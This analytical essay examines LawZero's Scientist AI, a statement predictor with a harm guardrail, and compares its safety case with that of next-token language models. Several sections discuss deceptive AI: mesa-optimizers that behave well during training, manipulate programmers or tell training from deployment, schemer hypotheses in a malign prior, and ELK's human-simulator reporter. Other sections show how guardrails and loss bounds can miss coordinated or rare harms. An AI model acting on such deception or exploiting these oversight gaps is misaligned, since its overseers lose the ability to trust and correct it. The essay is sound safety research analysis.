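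The swindler's letter likewise enters the dataset as the fact that a particular company claimed, on a particular date, that its fund had never lost money. Training on this record does not teach the network to continue the sales pitch.

It is not always obvious whether a record is a factual statement or a communication act. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, but the 2026 paper treats scientific theories that people have communicated as communication acts. Under the paper's stricter rule, an article about smoking and cancer would show only that its authors made the claim, and the predictor would have to infer the link from the evidence. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but do not yet provide a finished procedure.

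In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raises the related worry that many people would distrust any database of certified truths. Bengio answers that a small percentage of errors should make little difference, and that some hard facts are easy to obtain, such as machine-checked proofs and the outputs of computer programs. These facts are mainly meant to teach the network the form of a statement about the world, as opposed to a statement about what somebody said. Users can then ask about psychology or politics in the same form, although it remains an open question whether the form means the same thing in those subjects.

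### Making truth part of the explanation

Relabelling the data would not be enough by itself. Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly every record would be a communication act, and a network could predict many of these from one another. It could learn that people who make one claim tend to make another, without estimating whether either is true.

Requirement 4.6 of the 2026 design is meant to prevent this. Whenever a communication act asserts a claim X, the system must include "X is true" among the unobserved statements it uses to explain that act. The network therefore has to give X a probability, even if no observation settles whether X is true.

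A simplified calculation shows how this affects training. Let t be the network's current probability that X is true. Let a be the probability that a source would assert X if it were true, and b the probability that the source would assert it if it were false. The probability of the record is then

P(record) = a × t + b × (1 − t),

and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of this number.

Suppose a careful laboratory reports that a drug works, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. If t is 0.5, the report has probability 0.5 and loss 0.69. Raising t to 0.6 raises the report's probability to 0.56 and lowers the loss to 0.58. Training therefore raises t, the probability that the drug works, even though the dataset doesn't include that claim as a fact.

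The Flat Earth Society would probably make its claim whether or not the Earth was accelerating upward. If the probability of its making the claim is 0.9 in both cases (a = b = 0.9), the record has a probability of 0.9 whatever the value of t, the probability that the Earth is accelerating upward. Training on the record would therefore not change t, and neither would training on a thousand copies of the same web page. Measurements of gravity do change t, because gravity is slightly weaker at the equator than at the poles, which is hard to reconcile with a flat Earth accelerating upward as a whole.

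A thousand extra copies would affect a next-token predictor differently, because they would make the claim more common in its training text. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio says a language model would start repeating the flat-Earth claim if trained on it often enough. Wiblin objects that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agrees that they do when they recognise the theory and aren't playing the part of a believer, but he thinks they clearly reproduce biases that most people share.

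Wiblin's objection has some force. A good language model already distinguishes between what different kinds of people would say, and Bengio agrees that current models probably represent the truth internally because it helps them predict. But he complains that users have no reliable way to ask for it. Requirement 4.6 is supposed to provide one by training the network to assign probabilities to claims written in ordinary language.

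### Proposing explanations and judging them

People rarely make a claim only because it is true. They may be joking, mistaken or paid to make it. The design includes a trained component, the Explainer, to find such reasons. It generates a small set of unobserved statements that might account for a record or help to answer a question, and it can also suggest how those statements depend on one another.

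The Explainer proposes statements worth considering without assessing whether they are true, and the Predictor then gives each one a probability. Bengio and colleagues need the Explainer because nobody could add up the contributions of every potentially relevant statement.

Suppose a user asks whether the fund in the letter has never lost money. The Explainer proposes the statement that the letter's author is a swindler, and the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.9. The system then repeatedly draws "true" or "false" for the statement at those odds, and each time queries the Predictor for the probability that the fund has never lost money, given that draw. The Predictor returns 0.05 when the draw is "true" and 0.95 when it is "false", so the average approaches 0.14. The user gets a reason to doubt the letter from the same evidence that led the next-token predictor to write manipulative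 text.

The user can also see which proposed statements affected the answer. But if the Explainer omits the possibility of fraud, the result depends on how well the Predictor accounts for it on its own, because Requirement 4.6 guarantees only that the system considers the claim itself.

Bengio and colleagues compare the Explainer's output to a chain of thought, the intermediate text that many language models generate before answering. In their design, each step is a statement with a probability, and these probabilities must be consistent with one another. A step that looks convincing but does not support the conclusion should make the probabilities inconsistent and increase the training loss. Ordinary next-token training has no such check, because an unsound argument that people often write is a good prediction.

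### Why imitation should stop paying

Next-token training lowers a model's loss when it gives high probability to the words a swindler would write next, whereas Scientist AI training does so when the model accounts for the fact that the swindler wrote them. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model trained the second way treats expressions of goals as evidence to explain, not as drives to adopt.

Bengio and colleagues also expect facts to explain the data more simply than habits of speech do. If a bridge has collapsed, that fact helps to explain news reports in several languages, an engineer's letter and an insurance claim. A model without it would have to account for each separately. They present this as an assumption for researchers to test.

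Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* compares an ordinary AI to an actor who learns to imitate or please people, and the Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. The comparison helps explain the aim, but someone who thinks next-token predictors are safe could use it too, since they also separate the predictor from the characters it writes. The stronger reason to prefer the Scientist AI is that we can ask it whether someone, such as an accountant, is lying.

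LawZero makes two easily confused claims about imitation. The weaker claim is that the Predictor has no incentive to imitate undesirable text. This is plausible, because an imitation would not answer the questions that training scores the Predictor on. The stronger claim is that the Predictor never learns to imitate the deceptive or self-preserving patterns in human writing. This is too strong if it means that the Predictor never learns those patterns at all. To estimate whether a certain person said a certain thing, the Predictor must have learned a lot about how people talk, and Bengio and colleagues hold that ordinary next-token probabilities could in principle be recovered from its answers.

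LawZero is more careful when it says that contextualization blocks one route to unintended goals, which leaves training with rewards to consequence invariance.

### Why not start from a language model?

Adapting an existing language model, which already contains a great deal of knowledge about language and the world, would be a much cheaper way to build a statement predictor. The short-term plan from 2025 does this by fine-tuning a leading model, meaning training it further on a narrower task, to generate explanations and estimate the risks of a proposed action. The result would serve as a guardrail that blocks an AI's actions when they seem too dangerous. Bengio and colleagues want something usable in case dangerous AI arrives before the full design is ready.

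The long-term plan is to train Scientist AI from scratch, to avoid both the risks of training with rewards and the tendency to imitate people. According to Remark 3.27 of the 2026 paper, the Scientist AI Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model. This follows from the paper's requirement that the Predictor train only on contextualized data, since a pretrained model has already learned from raw text.

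This decision makes sense only if training falls short of the optimum. If training always reached the one best solution, a network that started as a language model would give the same answers as one that started from random weights. Real training stops before that point, so the former language model may keep some of its old imitative behavior, particularly on questions that its new training rarely covered.

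The 2026 safety theorem also depends on where training starts, because it assumes that dangerous predictors are rare, at every level of loss, among the networks from which training might begin. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio defends this assumption by asking what evil could come from a randomly initialised network. That defence doesn't apply to a network that has already learned to imitate deceptive writers.

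Bengio accepts that fine-tuning an existing model would lose the mathematical guarantees, but thinks the result would probably be fine. He describes two experiments to gather evidence. The first would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The second would fine-tune a larger pretrained model and measure whether deception declines as fine-tuning continues.

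In the second experiment, the researchers also want to show that the model doesn't become less capable. But Bengio reports that most open-weight models, whose internal numbers are public, score lower on tests after even a little fine-tuning on anything. He suspects that their developers trained them too closely to the tests. A fall in scores would therefore not show that the Scientist AI objective had made the model less capable.

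### What a good target has to provide

If LawZero is right, uniqueness plays a smaller role than the original argument suggests. It ensures that a fully trained predictor matches the target, but safety has to come from the target itself. If the target were harmful, a unique optimum would ensure that the predictor matched it too.

The posterior is safer than the distribution of text in one important respect. If the evidence suggests that somebody is planning a fraud, a next-token predictor may produce text that advances it, whereas the posterior gives a high probability to the harm the fraud would cause. Bengio and colleagues argue that this high probability would make the guardrail more cautious.

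But a true answer can still be dangerous, which is why the system has a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to serious harm, so the system withholds the answer even though it may be honest.

Even an exact posterior with a guardrail might not be safe enough. The guardrail checks whether each answer raises the log-odds of harm by too much. Suppose it permits increases of up to 0.02, and the system releases 100 answers that each add 0.01. Every answer passes the check, but if the increases add up, they total 1, which would raise a 1% risk to about 2.7%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that the exact posterior, with its guardrail, keeps the total risk within an acceptable limit.

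The unique-optimum argument also depends on the assumption that nobody has designed the prior or selected the data to steer the posterior towards harmful results. Suppose swindlers supplied the dataset and included only the years in which their fund made money. The posterior might then give a high probability to the claim that the fund never loses money. A perfectly trained predictor would have to give it the same probability, even if every record in the dataset was true.

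## The case that a unique optimum clears neither predictor

Both views so far assume that training has brought the predictor to its unique optimum. No real network reaches that optimum, and a process with its own aims might survive in the gap between the two. Even a predictor that did reach its optimum might not be safe. A Bayesian predictor averages over hypotheses, and some of these could contain schemers who want to mislead whoever relies on the forecast. Someone who raises these objections can accept that the optimum is unique and still deny that this makes either predictor safe.

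### What a small loss can hide

The loss is an average, so a network can come very close to the lowest possible loss and still be badly wrong about rare questions. Suppose the right probability for some kind of question is 0.9 and the network gives 0.1. Under log loss, this error raises the expected loss on each such question by 1.76 nats. If one question in a billion is of this kind, the average loss rises by less than two billionths of a nat, which is far too little to notice. The arithmetic is the same for next tokens and for statements.

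*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a possible cause of such a pattern. Training could produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The paper is the source of the deceptive alignment story that Cohen and Hutter answer, in which a process with its own goal behaves well only while training could still change it. Such a network might even try to stop training from changing it, by exploiting a flaw in the software it runs on or manipulating its programmers.

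Until then, its answers and loss match those of an honest network. Uniqueness doesn't help, because it only rules out a second optimal set of answers. The mesa-optimizer gives the optimal answers to the questions sampled in training and different answers to the rest. For a next-token predictor, the rest are the strings missing from the corpus. The statement predictor's loss formally covers every question in a fixed family, but a training run can only sample some of them, so the gap is similar in practice.

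The statement predictor may even end up further from its optimum than the next-token predictor. A next-token predictor learns from text that people wrote, which is a sample from the distribution it has to match, but nobody has samples from the posterior over theories. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Training can measure how good a theory is after trying it, but it may never try some of the best ones, which then get too little weight. Their partial remedy is to supply every theory that human scientists have already proposed.

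### A bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that, whatever happens inside the network, causing serious harm takes many errors that fit together, and that training is very unlikely to produce such a set. Their Theorem 5.26 turns this argument into a bound. They don't try to prove that no mesa-optimizer will form.

The theorem concerns one harm that the designers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if its whole deployment, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering anything. The test uses the honest posterior's estimate of the harm, not the predictor's own.

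Now sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss. In each band, some share of randomly initialised networks is dangerous. Let R be the largest such share in any band, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases the share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Dangerous networks make up at most a fraction R of any band at initialization, so they make up at most C × R of it after training. The overall chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R. For example, if at most one network in a trillion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion.

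The difficulty lies in R and C, which nobody can calculate. A randomly initialised network almost never predicts well, so in the low-loss bands R describes the networks you would get by redrawing random weights until a network happened to predict as accurately as a trained one. Nobody can run that experiment. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors, which could show that R is large but not that it is small.

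Their reason for expecting a small R is geometric. A predictor's errors can be represented as an arrow with one coordinate for each question. The loss roughly fixes the arrow's length, and the predictor is dangerous only if the arrow points largely along the coordinates that matter for the harm. In the simplest case, the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. If 10,000 of a million coordinates matter for the harm, they then account for 1% of the squared length on average. The chance that they account for 10% or more is below 10⁻³¹⁰⁰⁰, according to the formula in the paper's appendix.

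According to the appendix, this reasoning weakens if the dangerous errors lie in directions where the loss barely changes, because many networks with the same loss could then share them. Errors on rare questions barely change the loss, as the one-in-a-billion example shows.

Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in training selects for harm. Danger would have to correlate by accident with something that training does select for, such as capability or coherence. But people who worry about mesa-optimizers expect that correlation. If searching for good plans helps a network predict chess games and business decisions, training will favour networks that contain a planner, because they are more accurate. If such networks are also more often dangerous, training increases the dangerous share even though it never rewards harm.

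To check whether C is small, the 2026 paper proposes comparing networks of equal loss to see whether the quantities that guide training, such as gradients, predict which networks are dangerous in some milder, measurable sense. Until somebody does this, a small C is a conjecture. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

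### Ten thousand errors with one cause

The idea that dangerous predictors are rare goes back to a talk by Bengio (2025), *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, which illustrated it with the game of Go. Perhaps one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and a player makes about 100 moves, so the chance of winning by playing at random is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Go programs play 100 good moves in a row only because their training rewards winning. The Scientist AI's training has no comparable reward for steering people.

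The 2026 version of the example is a mental-health chatbot with a Scientist AI guardrail. To do severe harm to 100 users, the chatbot might need the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of the predictors at a given loss make any particular error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

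This result depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the same 1% of predictors make every one of the errors, because they treat a warm tone as a sign that a reply is harmless. Each error still occurs in 1% of predictors, and so does the full set. An error rate of 0.01 is therefore compatible with any joint probability up to 0.01. Even if only one predictor in a million has the flaw, and the flaw causes each error with probability 0.9999, the chance of all 10,000 errors is about 4 in 10 million.

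Bengio and colleagues offer their figure only as an illustration and correctly note that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but this leaves R without an estimate. We should expect shared causes in a neural network because it uses the same parameters for every question. A mesa-optimizer would be one such cause.

A counterargument is that training can find a shared cause of errors more easily than scattered errors. A network that misjudges every warm reply will also do so in training. Suppose that 1% of the training questions concern such replies, that the right probability of harm is 0.1, and that the flawed network gives 0.01. Under log loss, each of these answers adds 0.14 nats, so the average loss rises by 0.0014 nats, which training can act on.

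But if the flaw appears only in the hundredth message to a lonely user, and only one in 100,000 of those questions is like that, the rise is 0.000000014 nats. The 2026 design requires questions about harm to make up at least a fixed share of training, but it doesn't specify how often each kind must appear. I would put more weight on the choice of those frequencies than on any figure with 20,000 zeros.

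### The same theorem for text

The bound is arithmetic, so it also holds for next-token predictors, but the reasons for thinking that R and C are small may not apply to them.

Some of the argument's premises also hold for next-token predictors. The next-token loss has a unique minimum on the contexts that occur in the corpus, and pretraining on a fixed archive uses no signal from the effects of the model's answers. A next-token predictor also usually starts from random weights, so Bengio's remark that a randomly initialised network has no evil in it applies to it too.

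Training scores the statement predictor on how likely a given release is to lead to harm, but a next-token predictor's text corpus contains only what people have written about harm. A low loss on that text shows that the model can predict how people discuss danger, not that it can estimate the danger correctly. Developers could add a separate guardrail, but the whole system's safety would then depend on how they trained the guardrail.

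The theorem is also of little use unless the predictor's target is safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that the exact posterior, behind its guardrail, stays within the limit on harm. We have no reason to assume the same of the exact distribution of text. Consider a fraud that takes 100 messages, all of which keep to one cover story. A statement predictor would have to depart from its target many times to misjudge them all as harmless, but a next-token predictor can produce all 100 without departing from its target once. If swindlers write a tenth of such correspondences, a program that samples from the exact optimum will produce a complete fraud about one time in ten, because it accurately reproduces the coordination in the swindlers' messages.

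By the same geometric argument, if text sampled from the optimum exceeds the limit on harm, text from nearly every predictor close enough to the optimum will too. The dangerous share then approaches 1 in the lowest-loss bands, so R does too, and the bound rules nothing out. The 2026 paper's simpler fallback result, that a predictor approaching a safe target becomes safe in the limit, fails for text for the same reason.

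A defender of next-token predictors could save part of the theorem by counting a network as dangerous only if it causes more harm than a perfect imitator would. A network with an aim of its own would then have to depart from the target in a coordinated way, and most of the reasons for thinking such departures are rare would apply again. The revised theorem would offer some protection against steering but none against swindlers' letters, because a perfect imitator would write those too.

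### Schemers among the hypotheses

A predictor that computed its posterior exactly could not contain a mesa-optimizer left over from incomplete training. But Christiano's 2016 worry that the data might come from beings who plan to insert a harmful error would still apply. The worry concerns the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, which considers every computer program that could have generated the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

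Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains why such a hypothesis could be short. A few bits are enough to specify a universe with simple laws, and simple laws can produce very rich patterns. For example, Conway's Game of Life does so with a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few rules. Intelligent beings probably arise in some of these universes. They have a reason to influence the predictions if they work out that someone elsewhere is making decisions using programs like the one that specifies their universe.

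Christiano guessed that such programs might hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior weight, which is about the weight of a single program 20 or 30 bits long. An honest program also needs bits to specify our physics and to pick out, from the whole universe, the particular archive or sensor that produced the data. If the honest program needed 40 bits and the beings' program needed 30, the beings' program would start with 1,024 times the weight. The data would not reduce that lead as long as both programs fitted it equally well. Cohen and Hutter answer that a program that picks out our world directly, without the beings, should be shorter than the beings' program.

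*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different difficulty, which is that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't simulate anybody who uses it. But real predictors would use an approximation. A reader commenting on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) suggests considering only programs below a fixed length and running time. This makes the prior computable and preserves its main guarantee, that the predictor's total loss exceeds that of any efficient program in the set by at most roughly that program's length in bits.

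If the honest program is 1,000 bits long, the extra loss cannot exceed 1,000 bits, which is negligible over trillions of predictions. But giving a probability of 0.1 where 0.9 is right adds only about 2.5 bits of loss on average, so the guarantee allows nearly 400 such errors, when a schemer might need only one.

The problem can arise when the data are human writing. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who want to know what somebody in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. They ask the predictor now and give it the real answer only when the year is over, so a treacherous hypothesis could mislead them for a year before any evidence counted against it.

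### How a hypothesis earns its bits

Bengio and colleagues replied to Christiano in 2025 that a theory with a hidden agenda would be penalized for its extra length and its poorer fit. Using ten more bits to describe the agenda would cut the theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more. The fit would probably suffer because the network has limited computing power, and using some of it to plan a takeover would make its predictions less precise elsewhere. They add that the threat needs more research.

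These penalties count against an honest theory with an agenda added to it. The program in Christiano's story is a different theory, which might be shorter than the honest one and fit the data just as well until the beings decide otherwise. The prior in the 2026 design is also meant to favour short causal models, but it gives every candidate model some weight, so the length penalty alone doesn't exclude such a program.

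A ten-bit penalty also doesn't exclude schemers who help explain the data. In the investment letters, the line asking the reader not to tell the family was 81 times as common among swindlers as among honest sellers. Two independent clues of that strength favor a swindler by 6,561 to 1, so a hypothesis that starts out 1,024 times less probable because it includes a swindler ends up about 6.4 times as probable as its rival. Human writing is full of such clues, so any good model of it will give a lot of weight to people who lie and make plans. The length penalty removes only the agents who don't explain enough of the data to offset the length they add.

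An accurate posterior will therefore include models of schemers, which the two predictors treat differently. In Appendix C of the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that a posterior can model malicious agents without being one. If a malicious agent became the main explanation of the data, users could find out by asking the predictor for its explanations, and the system would also become more cautious.

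Suppose the posterior gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that a schemer is waiting to exploit an answer. If that hypothesis is true, releasing the answer leads to harm with probability 0.9. In every other case, including when the answer is withheld, the probability of harm is 0.001. Releasing the answer therefore raises the overall probability of harm from 0.001 to about 0.046, an increase of 3.9 in log-odds, and a cautious guardrail would withhold it. If a Bayesian next-token predictor gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that a schemer is writing the text, a program that samples from it will write as the schemer about one time in twenty.

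This defence assumes that the hypothesis represents the schemer as harmful. But Christiano's beings control everything their program predicts, so they would keep its probability of harm low. Averaging over hypotheses still helps. If an honest hypothesis puts the probability of harm at 0.9 and the beings' program puts it at zero, equal weights give 0.45, which is still high. The beings would need almost 99% of the weight to bring the average below 0.01. So a statement predictor with a cautious guardrail can withstand a minority of such hypotheses, while a program that samples text would sometimes follow them. If the beings' hypotheses held nearly all the weight, uniqueness would make both predictors worse, since training would push them towards the beings' answers.

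Appendix C treats a schemer in the network's weights, rather than in the posterior, as a departure from the posterior. This case therefore also depends on R and C, for which there is no estimate.

### A predictor that models itself

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues hoped to keep the predictor from becoming aware of its own situation, since it has no memory between questions and users can avoid mentioning it in their questions. One critic replied that a sufficiently powerful system will probably form hypotheses about itself anyway, and that any mismatch between its model of the world and reality could produce something like a persistent goal. For example, a predictor whose model wrongly ruled out a certain bank's failure would favour that bank in hundreds of answers, even with no hidden goal of helping it.

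The 2026 design makes part of this objection hard to avoid, because a predictor that forecasts the effects of releasing its own answers has to represent those answers as causes. A next-token predictor can also learn about itself from the many pages people have written about language models.

At the exact optimum, this knowledge does not change which answers are correct, but short of it, the knowledge could let a mesa-optimizer tell training from deployment. A predictor without memory would have to do this from a single input, and a reference to events after its training data ends would be a strong hint. Developers can make the hint less reliable for a statement predictor by including invented future events in its training questions. The hint is much more reliable for a predictor trained on ordinary pretraining text, which, apart from fiction and forecasts, describes nothing later than the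 day the developers collected it.

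## Whether inferring what is true requires modelling the people who wrote about it

A statement predictor estimates what is true mostly from testimony, because contextualization turns nearly every document into a record that somebody said something. Suppose a record shows that an author called a drug safe. To estimate whether it is safe, the predictor has to work out how likely the author was to call the drug safe if it was, and if it wasn't. That requires a model of the author, including any motive to mislead.

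### One model of the author, two answers

Suppose half of all new drugs are safe. Of the authors who write about them, 60% are candid and always report the truth, and 40% are promoters who call every drug safe. A text about a new drug breaks off at "This drug is", and the next word will be either "safe" or "harmful".

A next-token predictor has to give the probability that the next word is "safe". Candid authors write it about half of all drugs and promoters write it about all of them, so the probability is

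0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70.

A statement predictor receives the record that the author wrote "safe" and has to give the probability that the drug is safe. Every author calls a safe drug safe, so in half of all cases the drug is safe and the author says so. Dividing by the overall probability of the word gives

0.5 / 0.70 = 0.714.

The two numbers are close only by coincidence, and they move apart when the predictor knows what kind of author is writing.

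| Author | Probability that the next word is "safe" | Probability that the drug is safe, once the author has written "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.70 | 0.714 |
| Promoter | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Candid | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the author is a promoter, they are certain to use the word whether or not the drug is safe, so the probability that it is safe stays at its prior of 0.5.

Both predictors can get all of these numbers from the same model of drugs and authors, but they report different results from it. A next-token predictor could predict this one word by memorising that "safe" follows 70% of the time. But suppose the author writes "safe" and the text continues, "An independent laboratory then tested the drug and found it". If the laboratory always reports correctly, the next word is "safe" with probability 0.714. Real text contains far too many such situations to memorise a frequency for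 each, so a good next-token predictor also has to infer something about the drug.

Even counting votes among authors requires assumptions about them. If ten authors independently call the drug safe, the probability that it is safe is 0.9999. If nine of them copied the first, the probability stays at 0.714, where it was after the first author's report. The predictor therefore has to estimate who copied whom as well as who is honest.

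Statisticians have studied this problem since the late 1970s, when Dawid and Skene proposed a model for combining unreliable reports. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, their model treats the correct answer as an unobserved variable. It gives each person a table of how often they choose each answer for each possible correct answer, and assumes that people's errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Given the tables and the base rates, Bayes' rule identifies the most probable answer. The tables are usually unknown, so statisticians have to estimate them from the same reports.

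### The same text from opposite authors

Now replace the candid authors with contrarians, who always write the opposite of the truth, and keep the promoters as they were. Contrarians call a drug safe when it is harmful, which is half the time, so the probability of the word "safe" is again 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.70. But only promoters now call a safe drug safe. The probability that the drug is safe, given that the author says so, is

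0.4 × 0.5 / 0.70 = 0.286.

More text of this kind doesn't distinguish the two models. Suppose ten authors write independently about one drug, and six call it safe while four call it harmful. If the authors are a mixture of candid people and promoters, the drug must be harmful, because none of them would call a safe drug harmful. If they are a mixture of contrarians and promoters, it must be safe. Both models give these ten reports the same probability, and this is true of any other set of reports.

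A next-token predictor makes the same predictions with either model, so using the wrong one does not make them worse. A statement predictor has to weigh the two models, and the text does not favour either. If the prior gives them equal weight, a single report of "safe" leaves the probability that the drug is safe at 0.5. If the prior favours the candid model by 9 to 1, the probability is 0.9 × 0.714 + 0.1 × 0.286 = 0.671. After the ten mixed reports, the probability that the drug is safe equals the weight on the contrarian model, which is 0.5 under the first prior and 0.1 under the second.

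People who start from different priors often come to agree as data accumulate. In this example they would agree about the next word but never about the drug. Enough text determines the optimum for next-token prediction in the contexts it covers, whatever the developers' prior. The optimum for inferring what is true is also unique, but only because somebody chose a prior, and more testimony would never correct a poor choice.

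The same problem affects the earlier laboratory example. Training raised t, the probability that the drug works, only because we assumed that the laboratory would report success with probability a = 0.8 if the drug worked and b = 0.2 if it didn't. A real network has to learn a and b as well. With these values and t = 0.6, the report of success has probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. It has the same probability if the network has a = 0.2, b = 0.8 and t = 0.4, but then further training on the report lowers t. Requirement 4.6 makes the network give the claim a probability, but it doesn't determine whether a report of success should raise or lower that probability.

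Bengio and colleagues (2026) mention a harmless case of the same kind. A causal model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds can't be told apart from one in which the pounds determine the kilograms. But those two models always predict the same masses, whereas the candid and contrarian models give different answers about whether the drug is safe.

Few people are probably contrarians. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) reports that workers on crowdsourcing platforms at worst answer at random, and don't deliberately give wrong answers. But it also notes that workers' answers don't determine the parameters of crowd-labeling models without some added condition. And people sometimes reverse the truth on particular subjects. For example, a company that praises its finances most loudly when it is near bankruptcy is close to being a contrarian. To detect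 this, a predictor needs some evidence about the company's finances besides what people say about them.

### Tying words to facts

The direct measurements in Scientist AI's dataset are evidence of this kind, and a few of them can show how to interpret a great deal of testimony. Suppose the dataset includes drugs measured to be safe. Under the candid model every author calls such a drug safe, while under the contrarian model only the promoters, 40% of authors, do. Each time an author calls a measured-safe drug safe, the odds in favour of the candid model rise by a factor of 2.5. Ten such reports raise them by a factor of about 9,500. Even if the two models began with equal weight, the probability that an unmeasured drug is safe, given that an author calls it safe, then returns to 0.714.

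This works only if authors treat measured and unmeasured drugs alike, but people lie less when somebody can check. Suppose promoters tell the truth about drugs with published measurements and call all other drugs safe. Every author then looks candid on the measured drugs. On the others, the word "safe" appears 70% of the time, either because some authors are promoters or because all are candid and 70% of the unmeasured drugs are safe. An unmeasured drug called safe is safe with probability 0.714 under the first explanation and with certainty under the second. If several authors write about each drug, their disagreements reveal the promoters, but if each drug has only one author, the text fits both explanations.

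The 2026 design requires future events to follow causal mechanisms that already operate in the past, but this doesn't ensure that people are as honest about claims that can't be checked as they are about claims that can. Bengio and colleagues also class intentions and beliefs as unobservable, so the predictor can only estimate the probability that an author is a promoter.

They also appeal to semantic anchoring, the expectation that a statement keeps its ordinary meaning because it has to fit so much evidence at once. "The drug is safe" has to fit with paraphrases, translations, logical consequences, measurements and claims from many sources. The same words also name both the latent truth and what an author asserts, so a network that learns one shared representation for both can describe the data more briefly. A strange hidden meaning would take extra bits to describe, so it would have to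 improve predictions enough to offset them.

Semantic anchoring can rule out some contrarians. Suppose a drug is safe for adults but harmful to children. A contrarian who reverses every sentence will write that it is harmful to adults and safe for children. The same contrarian will also write "It is safe for both", because that is false, and this contradicts the claim that the drug harms adults. If most authors did this, text would contain far more of these contradictions than it does.

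A more careful contrarian reverses only the two basic claims and reasons correctly from there. This contrarian says the drug is harmful to adults and safe for children, so it isn't safe for both. These claims are consistent, so it would take a measurement to show that they are false.

LawZero's case for accuracy therefore depends on two assumptions about what the predictor will learn. Assumption 4.10 is that, with enough data, the causal models with most of the posterior weight will typically give facts about the world a central role in explaining what people say. This is plausible because one fact, such as a bridge collapse, can explain several news reports. Bengio and colleagues add that facts constrain one another in a way that claims don't. Records of two people making contradictory claims can both be accurate, but the claims can't both be true.

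Under Assumption 4.11, a predictor with enough contextualized data and computing power won't confidently exclude the intended reading of a question unless the evidence justifies it. If the predictor is unsure which meaning applies, its probability should reflect this. For example, suppose it gives 9 to 1 odds that "safe" has its ordinary meaning and not the reverse. After a report from a mixture of candid authors and promoters, it should answer 0.671 instead of the 0.714 it would give if it were certain of the ordinary meaning, and a cautious guardrail should treat the difference as added risk. Bengio and colleagues start their argument for this assumption from the evident language skills of existing models, but they accept that such skills don't guarantee that a latent variable means what its words ordinarily mean.

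They call both assumptions premises to be tested, not results, and suggest several tests. Paraphrases and translations of a claim should receive the same probability, and contradictory claims shouldn't both receive high ones. Researchers could also compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that somebody would assert it, especially in subjects where the training data contained almost only assertions. These tests could detect a predictor that responds to wording, but would be much less likely to detect one that consistently estimates what well-informed people believe.

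### Reporting what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this failure with an AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what a security camera will show. Its developers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to judge correctly.

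Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, the direct translator, puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the general problem of training a model to report the information it has when people can't check its answers. Mistakes in the human labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so scores better than the direct translator.

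Scientist AI's training doesn't use human judgements as the correct answers to questions about latent truths, but its data come from people, who write what they believe. Suppose experts correctly judge whether a drug is safe for 90% of drugs, and each article reports the expert view correctly 95% of the time. An article then agrees with the truth only 86% of the time. If the network explains the articles with a single unobserved variable, the average loss per article is about 0.20 nats when that variable follows the expert view and 0.40 when it follows the truth. Training therefore favours a variable that follows the expert view, even if the variable is named "the drug is safe".

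The Explainer can reduce this problem by proposing "experts believe the drug is safe" as a separate statement. The network can then use the truth to explain the belief, and the belief to explain the articles. If experts believe the drug is safe, the correct probability that it is safe is 0.9, but a network that treats belief as equivalent to truth would output 1. Training penalises this error only if some record depends on the truth other than through expert belief, such as a measured death rate among patients.

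Records of past mistakes are especially useful for testing whether a predictor estimates what is true or only what experts believe. If experts once called a drug safe and later measurements showed that it was harmful, a predictor that reports what experts believed at the time will get the case wrong. But a predictor that reports what experts would eventually conclude will get it right, so it can pass the test without estimating the truth.

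Christiano and colleagues find the same pattern as they improve the training labels in their diamond example. They consider labels from a person who tampered with the camera and so knows what happened, and then labels from people with AI assistants that help them understand the world. Each time, a reporter that simulates the better-informed labeller fits the new labels.

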